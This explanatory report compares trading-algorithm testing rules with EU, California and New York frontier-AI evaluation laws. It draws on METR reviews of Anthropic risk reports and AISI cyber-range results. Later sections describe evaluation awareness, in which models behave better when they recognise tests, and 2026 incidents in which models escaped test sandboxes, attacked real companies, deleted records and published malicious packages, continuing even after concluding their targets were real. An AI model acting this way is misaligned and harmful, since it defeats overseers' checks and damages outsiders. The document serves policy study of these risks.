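Chance alone would move a total of 240 by about 15, roughly its square root, from one year to the next. If a new rule halved the total to 120, the effect would be clear within a single year.

The estimate can't show whether anything improved. SEC staff made it to calculate the hours institutions spend on paperwork, and in 2024 they left the assumptions for each institution unchanged. It combines disruptions with intrusions by hackers and breaches of the rules. It also leaves out ordinary trading firms such as Knight and counts problems in live systems rather than faults that tests caught.

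The actual reports would be much more informative, and the SEC says they help it find recurring problems. However, the SEC treats them as confidential, as it confirmed in its 2023 proposal to extend the regulation. It may therefore know whether US exchanges have become more reliable since 2015, but outsiders cannot check.

European supervisors could collect numbers of a similar size from trading firms, starting with counts of failed tests and orders stopped by hard blocks. ESMA already expects firms to count how often their pre-trade controls are triggered, but has not announced plans to publish totals.

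## What do frontier AI evaluation rules require?

After nearly nine years, it is still unclear how well the trading rules work, and the rules for frontier AI models are much newer. The EU's requirements took effect on 2 August 2025 and California's on 1 January 2026. New York's take effect on 1 January 2027. Of the three laws, only the EU's requires developers to test their models. The two American laws require developers to publish how they assess the most serious risks, and allow penalties for developers that depart from what they published.

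### Which models the laws cover

The testing duties in the EU's AI Act apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which the law firm Steptoe describes as models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can designate others.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties apply only to developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act has used the same two thresholds since the state amended it in 2026.

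Suppose a company with revenue of $2 billion a year trains a model called Wren using 5 × 10²⁵ operations. That is five times the EU threshold and half the American one, so the company must test Wren to sell it in Europe but does not have to report on it to California. If the next version takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations, all three laws will apply.

The experts who drafted the detailed guidance for the EU's AI Act assumed that it would bind only about 5 to 15 developers, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the Act. They also warned that the computing threshold might soon fail to identify the right developers.

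### What the EU requires

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" (text reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*). They must also conduct and document adversarial testing, which means attacking their own models to find weaknesses. They must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. Like RTS 6, the article specifies no test scenarios and sets no pass mark.

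The details are in a Code of Practice that the Commission published on 10 July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's Safety and Security chapter the clearest account yet of how the EU expects developers to test. Signing the code is voluntary, but under Article 55 a developer that neither follows an approved code nor complies with a European standard must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting its duties.

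If Wren's developer has signed, its work begins well before release. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) treats evaluations as part of a model's whole lifecycle. The developer therefore runs lighter tests at points it has fixed in advance, for instance each time the computing used in training doubles. Before release it carries out a full assessment. This has to cover at least four dangers:

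- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- loss of human control over the model
- harmful manipulation of people

The developer must also write down in advance what level of risk it will accept. For example, it might decide to release a model that can take over a company's network unaided only if the safeguards have withstood skilled testers for a month. RTS 6 does not require trading firms to set a similar limit for their simulations. The AI developer chooses its own limit, which could be lenient, but the Commission's AI Office can see it and object.

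The requirement for outside testing is the larger departure from the trading rules. An appendix to the chapter requires independent external evaluators to test the model as well, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A developer is exempt if it cannot find a qualified evaluator or can show that its model is "similarly safe" to another that has already complied with the Code.

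That second exemption depends partly on comparable benchmark scores, and the developer first judges whether it applies, as a trading firm first judges whether a change is material.

Developers send the results to the AI Office in a Model Report, normally by the day of release. A developer acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim one. A developer must update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and sooner if it has reason to think its earlier conclusions no longer hold. The public may see only a summary, and Article 55 makes the information officials obtain confidential.

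The Commission does not approve models in advance. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, gain access to models and order recalls. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) describes these powers as following a one-year grace period. The Commission can also evaluate models itself. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which for Wren's developer is $60 million. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

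### California and New York

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what they do to prevent one, and how they use outside assessors, but it lists no tests. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, through means such as a weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.

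The developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report summarises the risk assessments carried out under the framework, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details but must explain the redactions.

Large developers have an indirect duty to test, because they must comply with the frameworks they publish. If Wren's developer promises to test every model's hacking ability and then skips the test, it breaks the law. But it is hard to say what would count as a breach if it promises only to "consider relevant evaluations". Under the trading rules, even a firm with a vague testing policy must run a conformance test and, once a year, test its systems at twice their peak traffic.

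California goes further than the EU text on models that a company uses only in-house. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they propose. They must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, which for Wren's developer is 0.05% of annual revenue, a sixtieth of the EU maximum.

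New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill than California's law. The RAISE Act of June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law. The amended Act drops the bar on release and cuts the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. It requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and creates an oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers.

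The table uses the same columns as the earlier table of trading duties.

| Duty (law) | Who does it | Who sees the result | What triggers a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation and adversarial testing (EU AI Act, Article 55) | The developer | The AI Office, which can demand the documents | The article names no trigger |
| Full risk assessment (EU Code of Practice) | The developer, plus outside evaluators unless an exemption applies | The AI Office, in the Model Report | A new model, or a change that undermines earlier conclusions; a six-monthly update for the most capable models |
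| Risk framework (SB 53) | The large developer | The public | A yearly review; the developer must publish a material change within 30 days |
| Transparency report (SB 53) | The large developer; outside testers only if it chooses | The public | A new or substantially modified model |
| Summary of risks from internal use (SB 53) | The large developer | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule |
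| Framework and transparency report (RAISE Act, from 2027) | The large developer | The public and New York's oversight office | Much as under SB 53 |

### Tests by agreement

Governments also test models under voluntary arrangements. The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the science ministry, tests what developers let it test and cannot block a release. In one exercise, it gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge on a simulated network 43 times, with the usual safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that in nine of the runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. The institute published its own report of the incident on 4 August 2026, so working under a voluntary agreement did not prevent it from releasing an awkward result.

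The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department. In August 2024 its predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major models before and after release. The centre has also tested Chinese models that anyone can download, which it can do without permission. In China, the developer Z.ai has worked with an academy under the industry ministry on what it called "general safety issues", according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group that surveys AI companies' safety practices.

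Private evaluators also need the developer's consent, and the terms can be restrictive. Before Claude Mythos 5.1 was released in September 2026, the non-profit evaluator METR assessed how well it could do AI research. METR was unpaid and had ten business days of access to run its own tests. It relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could edit the summary, but METR (2026) approved the final text and disclosed these terms.

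In the autumn, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team and said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. It also mentioned a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, though companies face no fine for breaking such a pledge.

### The bills in Congress

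Three bills would give the United States a federal regulator for frontier AI, but none is law. Only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would let the regulator block dangerous models without requiring approval for every release. If the regulator is slow or short of staff, a release can go ahead under a power to block, but must wait under an approval rule, as an algorithm does at an Indian exchange. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside the companies. None of the three would override stronger state laws. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described a leaked draft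 from Anthropic as a variation on the FRONTIER Act that would have overridden a good deal of state law.

### Does the EU law apply before release?

The first dispute over the EU's new powers is about testing. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models had left their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Euronews report that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. The office then sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said such requests cover security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models.

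On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only asked for information and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission had not announced a formal investigation of either company by 6 December.

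Lawyers who doubt the Commission's case point to Article 2(8) of the Act, which excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its release. The incidents happened during tests. On this reading, the Act requires developers to evaluate their models but does not regulate how safely they do it.

The opposite argument relies on Article 55, which requires developers to assess risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale and use. If everything before release lay outside the Act, that phrase would have almost nothing to apply to. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, which suggests that the Commission will make a similar argument.

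The two provisions can be reconciled. A developer might have no obligations while a model is still in the laboratory, but once it sells the model it would have to show that it had assessed the risks of the whole process, including the tests. This reading is an inference from the text, and no court has ruled on it. Its drawback is that the outcome would depend on whether the developer sold the model. One of Anthropic's incidents, from January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), and the company later sold that model. A model that never goes on sale would stay outside the Act.

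Anthropic has disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that it does not plan to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. California's law explicitly covers risks from in-house use, so its scope is wider on this point, although its testing duty is weaker.

### An outside check on a self-assessment

The closest AI equivalent of a trading firm's yearly self-assessment is a developer's report arguing that its own models are safe enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is one of the fullest. Its section on misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer did not intend) divides the argument into eight claims, including that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. The report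 rates the risk as low, up from Anthropic's rating of very low in February.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three METR researchers, describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. They saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples that the public version leaves out. Unlike the Dutch supervisors of trading firms, they did not inspect the company's systems or question its staff. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or deleted passages but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions after the company commented.

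METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or on training meant to give models good aims, and judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was also not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

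The reason for a verdict matters here because capability is the part that changes fastest. Suppose an assessor puts the chance that a model is able to cause a catastrophe at 2%, the chance that it is seriously misaligned at 10%, and the chance that monitoring would fail to stop it at 20%. If these are independent, the combined risk is:

0.02 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.0004, or 0.04%

If the next model certainly has the ability, the first figure becomes 1 and the risk rises fiftyfold to 2%, with the same training and monitoring. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why agreement based on a model's limited ability may no longer hold for the next release.

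The internal examples changed METR's opinion on one point, leading its reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the published report would therefore have thought too highly of a main safeguard. Trading supervisors had a similar experience when they examined the evidence behind firms' self-assessments.

In its self-assessment, Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not run on one channel for eleven months. About 50,000 people who gave feedback on the models had used that channel, in some 133 million exchanges, The Next Web reports. The disclosure suggests that Anthropic did not treat the self-assessment as a formality.

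METR had reached a similarly mixed verdict before. Its review of the February 2026 report, METR (2026), covered the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model could automate research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey. METR criticised the survey's sample size and question framing, and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

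No regulator ordered these reviews, whereas the PRA ordered one at Citigroup. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors but does not require them to use any. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can request an external review of a risk report but had not done so for this one, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

METR could say more when it had more access, but the public could check less of what it said. In November it published a *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic had shared extensive private data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold in July. In a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic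 in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still state its overall conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

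## Where does the comparison between trading algorithms and AI models break down?

As written, the AI laws resemble RTS 6, since both make developers answer for the risks of their own software. Several authors have recommended finance as a guide for regulating technology. INSEAD Knowledge's *Managing Systemic Risks in Tech* says financial risk management offers "invaluable lessons" for tech companies. *From Firms to Computation* (2025), a paper on AI governance, uses algorithmic trading as a case study and treats position limits and circuit breakers, which halt trading after a sharp price move, as automatic penalties for programs that cross a threshold. It also states that firms with transparent internal oversight have fewer flash crashes. But the passage it quotes in support proposes supervising the largest high-speed traders more closely, and nobody appears to have published a count of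 crashes by firm.

Two former CFTC commissioners, Dan Berkovitz and Kristin Johnson, were more cautious at a 2025 forum. According to Norm Ai's *Lessons Learned from Financial Services Regulation for the Era of Advanced AI*, both considered technology-neutral principles essential but expected AI to stretch them. Berkovitz pointed out that the main US laws on financial markets followed crises. *The Hare-Tortoise Race in Law & Technology* (Azzutti, 2025) likewise describes financial regulation as too often a reaction to crises.

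These arguments are about how law keeps up with technology, but whether a particular testing duty would work for AI depends more on the software being tested.

### Tests that look for success

Heron's testers check whether the program will malfunction by selling too much, too fast or at the wrong moment. Many AI evaluations look for dangerous capability instead. If a model succeeds at a harmful task, that success is not a bug to fix, so the developer has to decide who may use the model and with what safeguards.

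The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published such a test on 1 December 2026. It had built Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated network for practice attacks) that imitated the network of an invented company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI had planted a weak route for models to find in an earlier range, but its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says this one had no planted route. Three OpenAI models attacked it without human help and with their usual safeguards off. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the times and costs.

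| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Luck is an unlikely explanation, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row only about one time in 20 (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). In April, Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish an easier range, and AISI recorded success in only 3 of its 10 attempts.

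According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a misconfiguration gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended. They had no login details, but in effect they started as attackers with a foothold inside the network. The network also had no security team on watch, no cloud systems and no real users. The runs are therefore strong evidence that the models can take over a hardened network from a foothold inside it, and weaker evidence that they could break in from outside. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

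The error is relevant to OpenAI's classification of both Astra models as "Critical" for cyber capability, its top category. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that threshold by devising and carrying out a novel attack on a hardened target "end-to-end", given only a general goal. The institute concluded that its results support the rating. An attack that starts from a foothold is not quite end-to-end, but the models used original security research to find routes that nobody had planted.

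Readers can make this adjustment because the institute disclosed the error. In 2021, by contrast, Irish trading firms could not describe their test environments well enough for supervisors to judge the results.

The institute also calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling". GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompting, so its failures are weaker evidence than the Astra models' successes. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a similar gap between the generations using other tests, some on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17%, though neither solved any in the "elite" class.

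Capability also matters in trading. Citigroup's selling algorithm caused damage in 2022 while working as the bank expected, so trading firms could follow AI evaluators and measure how much a program can do.

### One job or any job

Heron only trades, so its testers can measure the result in shares and pounds. A frontier model can draft a contract or search a program for security flaws. Good results on one task are little evidence that it will do well on the other, and nobody can list in advance all the tasks it might be given. Johnson made a similar point when she described AI as infrastructure and not merely a product.

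*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that even the EU's AI Act is a poor fit for agents, which are AI systems that pursue complex goals with little human oversight. The Act was written before agents came into wide use. If a law about AI can become outdated that quickly, a law about share orders is an even less promising template for regulating agents.

The best reply is that RTS 6 does not require firms to test everything a trading program does. For example, it does not require Heron to get clients a good price. It concentrates on a few harms, such as disorderly markets and manipulation. The EU's Code of Practice for AI similarly names four dangers that every full assessment must cover. A short list makes the testing duty workable, but the tests will miss any harm that is not on it.

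Trading programs are also becoming less narrow. Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl, in *The Regulation of AI Trading from an AI Life Cycle Perspective*, expect AI to change how market participants behave and relate to one another. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2026), a survey, argues that the trading rules assume fairly static systems, which firms test, launch and then modify through a formal process. An agent that learns from market feedback can keep changing its strategy without a release date at which to test each new version.

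A frontier model released as a fixed version is closer to an ordinary trading algorithm in this respect. But customers can connect it to their e-mail, a web browser or a payment system, and it can then do things its testers never examined, even though the developer has not changed it.

### Harms without a number

A trading limit like the one on baskets at Citigroup's New York desk is easy to program because every order has a value. An AI model's output, such as a paragraph about chemistry, has no comparable figure, and the same code may help one user repair a network and another break into it.

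AI developers define their thresholds in words. For example, a model can reach OpenAI's Critical level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, but OpenAI does not specify how many. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that preliminary tests could not rule out that the model had reached this level, and it strengthened its safeguards in response.

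A filter that scans questions and answers can act as a limit, but it makes errors, and when dangerous requests are rare it can block far more harmless ones. Suppose that 10 in every million requests are dangerous, and that a filter catches 99% of them but also wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. Per million requests, it will block about 10 dangerous ones and 10,000 harmless ones. A developer who loosens the filter to please customers will let more dangerous requests through.

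Real filters interrupt ordinary work. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that when the testing firm Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5 on its general ability index, Anthropic's safeguards sent about 8% of the tasks to an older model.

Numerical limits in trading still depend on judgment, however. Someone has to decide what order size is dangerous, and Merrill Lynch set its cap far too high. Some actions of AI agents can also be capped. A company can limit how much money an agent spends, how many messages it sends or how many files it deletes, and enforce those limits with software that the agent cannot change. These caps would work much like hard blocks in trading, but they would not prevent a harmful answer to a question.

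### Software that can recognise a test

Given the same prices and settings, Heron will send the same orders in a simulation as in the live market. Some AI models can tell a test from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the test will overstate its safety.

Evidence that AI models can recognise tests has grown quickly since 2025. Early findings came from models' written reasoning, and *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) summarises several of them. Apollo Research, an evaluator, saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being in an evaluation in up to a third of its runs on tests for scheming. Anthropic reported that the rate of such remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. These figures are lower bounds, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

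Li and colleagues, two of whom work at the AI Security Institute, directly measured how well models can tell evaluations from real use. They showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. A score of 0.89 means that, given one random record of each kind, the model would rate the evaluation as more test-like about 89% of the time. Within each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best.

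Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound on spontaneous recognition of tests, because a model may spot a test when asked but never consider the question on its own. This assumes the model answers honestly, which they could not check. Their records of real use came from public collections and probably differ from any one company's traffic.

Other work from 2026 supports this. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it examined represented tests and real use differently in their internal states. In June, Anthropic described the rates of evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5 as "significant, and not always verbalized", and it reported that Claude Sonnet 5 made far more written remarks about tests than earlier models did. According to Longterm Wiki's *Evaluation Awareness*, Claude Opus 4.6's evaluation awareness was so severe that Apollo Research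 could not meaningfully assess whether the model was aligned.

Even a perfect score can then be hard to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases in a new test, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a clarification that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings" and should be considered alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives that awareness as one reason to doubt the company's main alignment test.

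An invented example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks, recognises 80% of tests, and always behaves well when it does. Testers will then see misbehaviour in only 2% of their tests:

0.10 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.02

In 100 tests, testers would have a 13% chance of seeing no misbehaviour (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). Without evaluation awareness, that chance would be about 0.003%.

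It is less clear how much real models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. Li and colleagues report that altering a model's internal representation of being tested also changed its conduct on safety tests, so the effect exists in at least some models. It does not always make a model look safer. Some models may misbehave because they have worked out that a simulation has no consequences. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found that different ways of thinking about a test have different effects on behaviour, so a single overall rate of awareness can be misleading.

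Trading firms told ESMA that they sometimes had to build a special version of their software to pass an exchange's certification. An inspector could find the difference by comparing that version with the one used for trading. The same comparison would not reveal whether an AI model behaves differently when tested, because the tested and released models are identical.

A stronger reply is that evaluation awareness does little to weaken evidence of danger. If GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the Zero Energy network, it had the skill to do so, whether or not it knew it was being tested. Evaluation awareness weakens reassuring results most, such as a failed attack by a model that may have held back, or a clean record on a test of behaviour.

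### No exchange in the middle

An exchange can reject Heron's orders or disconnect the bank even if all the bank's own controls have failed, but no outside body can block an AI model's answer before a person reads it.

The nearest equivalent to an exchange's controls exists for hosted models, which run on the developer's own computers. The developer can scan each request, refuse it, or close an account. But because the developer owns both the model and the filter, these controls are more like a bank's pre-trade controls than those of an independent exchange.

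Even that control disappears when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numerical settings that training produces. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model privately, and the developer sees none of the requests. On the institute's easier range, the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed models by about seven months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. One long attempt at a range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the cheaper model may not be as capable.

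If the seven-month gap persisted, an open-weight model could match GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability around April 2027. AISI warned against such projections, because its data did not show whether open models would repeat the most recent jumps in ability.

The contrast holds best for trading on exchanges. Much trading takes place elsewhere, and the London Metal Exchange could not see the huge private contracts that helped drive up the nickel price in 2022. Companies that rent out computing power could also serve as a point of control for AI, but a small model may run on machines its user already owns.

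### What can be taken back

Heron's bank can cancel every waiting order in seconds with its kill switch, but a developer that has published a model's weights cannot delete the copies on other people's computers. If a tester finds a dangerous capability a month later, the developer can warn potential victims but cannot remove the model.

Cancellation has limits in trading too, because a kill switch does not undo completed trades. Hosted AI models can also be withdrawn. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* reports that access to both models stopped on 12 June 2026 after a US export-control directive. The difference is therefore greatest between cancelling an order and withdrawing published weights, and much smaller for a hosted model. People still keep the answers a withdrawn model gave them.

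A trading firm can launch an algorithm such as Heron with small limits and learn from the pilot, but a developer cannot run a similar pilot by publishing part of a model's weights. This is a reason to test open-weight models more thoroughly than hosted ones.

### Who pays for a failure

Direct losses like Citigroup's and Knight's give trading firms a reason to test even if no law requires it. If someone uses an AI model in an attack that makes a hospital's computers fail, the hospital may never learn which model the attacker used, and the model's developer may pay nothing.

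Who bears the losses from a failure can greatly affect how much a firm spends on testing. Suppose a $4 million test lowers the chance of a disaster by one percentage point. For a firm that would lose $460 million, as Knight did, the test saves $4.6 million on average, more than it costs. Now suppose an AI disaster would cost the developer $200 million and everyone else $10 billion. The same test is worth $2 million to the developer and $102 million to society, so a developer that considered only its own losses would skip it.

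Trading firms, like AI developers, do not bear all the harm their failures cause. Investors whose automatic orders sold at the bottom of the Citigroup crash did not get their money back when prices recovered. The prospect of a loss also did not lead the bank to install the missing limit beforehand. AI developers risk fines, lawsuits and lost customers. Both industries need rules because their failures harm outsiders, but AI developers probably have less private incentive to test.

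Unlike a trading simulation cut off from the market, an AI test can harm outsiders. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 acted against real targets on the internet during the institute's hacking exercise in July 2026. The institute kept internet access off throughout its tests of the Astra models on Zero Energy.

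## Which features of the trading rules could AI evaluation rules use?

Lawmakers could borrow ten features of the trading rules for AI. One is keeping tests apart from live systems, which trading firms treat as routine and which an AI test has failed to do if it harms strangers. Nobody appears to have published a feature-by-feature comparison, so the adaptations suggested for each feature are inferences from the trading record unless attributed to a named author or company.

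### A sealed test environment

Knight Capital lost nearly $7.5 million in 2011 by trading on test data. The EU's RTS 6 requires firms to test algorithms in an environment separate from live trading, and ESMA refused to relax this rule in 2021. AI developers use sandboxes, isolated computing environments where a model can run programs without reaching anything outside. Neither Article 55 of the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53 sets a specific standard for sandboxes, and lawyers disagree about whether the EU law covers testing before release.

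In 2026 sandboxes failed at several leading developers. OpenAI disclosed the first case on 21 July, in which its models had entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests in which a model might have reached the internet. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all such tests the same day and had found three break-ins by 24 July.

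| Disclosed in 2026 | Model | How it reached the internet | What it did there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | Several OpenAI models | They exploited an unknown flaw to escape the sandbox | Entered Hugging Face's live systems |
| 30 July | Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | A configuration error left a connection open | Attacked a real company, copied its data and deleted records |
| 30 July | Claude Mythos 5 | A configuration error left a connection open | Published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems |
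| 30 July | An internal Anthropic research model | A configuration error left a connection open | Broke into one company's application |
| 4 August | Claude Mythos 5, in nine of 43 runs | The UK's AI Security Institute allowed access on purpose | Went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations |
| 5 August | A Meta model | A testing partner's error gave it access | Exploited a flaw in another company's service |
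| 9 September | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | A configuration error left a connection open | Broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task |

Anthropic's four incidents all happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice machine and retrieve secret data. The testing company Irregular built the environments. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The models also ran without the filters that Anthropic adds to released versions, as is usual in such tests.

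The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. In all four runs it eventually concluded in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing its package would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. The internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets before it broke into one, and stopped when it worked out that the company was real. When Anthropic re-ran that model from points within the same record, it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped only by luck.

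In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. By September it had changed its mind, having found biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 record to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and only unambiguous evidence stopped it. Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, because the company had never tested the models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its limits.

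The tests lacked ordinary precautions. Nobody checked every path to the internet before they began. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so a person or program monitoring them would have had plenty of time to intervene. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and generally reviewed only a sample of test records afterwards.

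Such a sample would probably have missed the July cases. They took up six of the 141,006 runs. If reviewers had read a random 1%, their chance of picking at least one of the six would have been:

1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.06, or 6%

Even a 10% sample would have had slightly less than a 50% chance. The two victims that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the break-ins either.

Meta and Google had similar problems. CP24's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that an error by Meta's testing partner gave the model internet access, and TechSpot's *Meta becomes the third AI giant in two weeks* identifies the partner as Irregular. Meta said its model had acted "in a manner similar to previously reported instances with other companies", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). Google confirmed in September that its Gemini models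 had also entered real companies' systems during tests, and The Indian Express put the number at three.

Anthropic found milder cases when it widened its search to tests that gave models internet access on purpose. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, groups them into four types: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, getting around a token or fee that protected data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal. Rijo (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic did not say how many cases it had found or what share of runs they made up.

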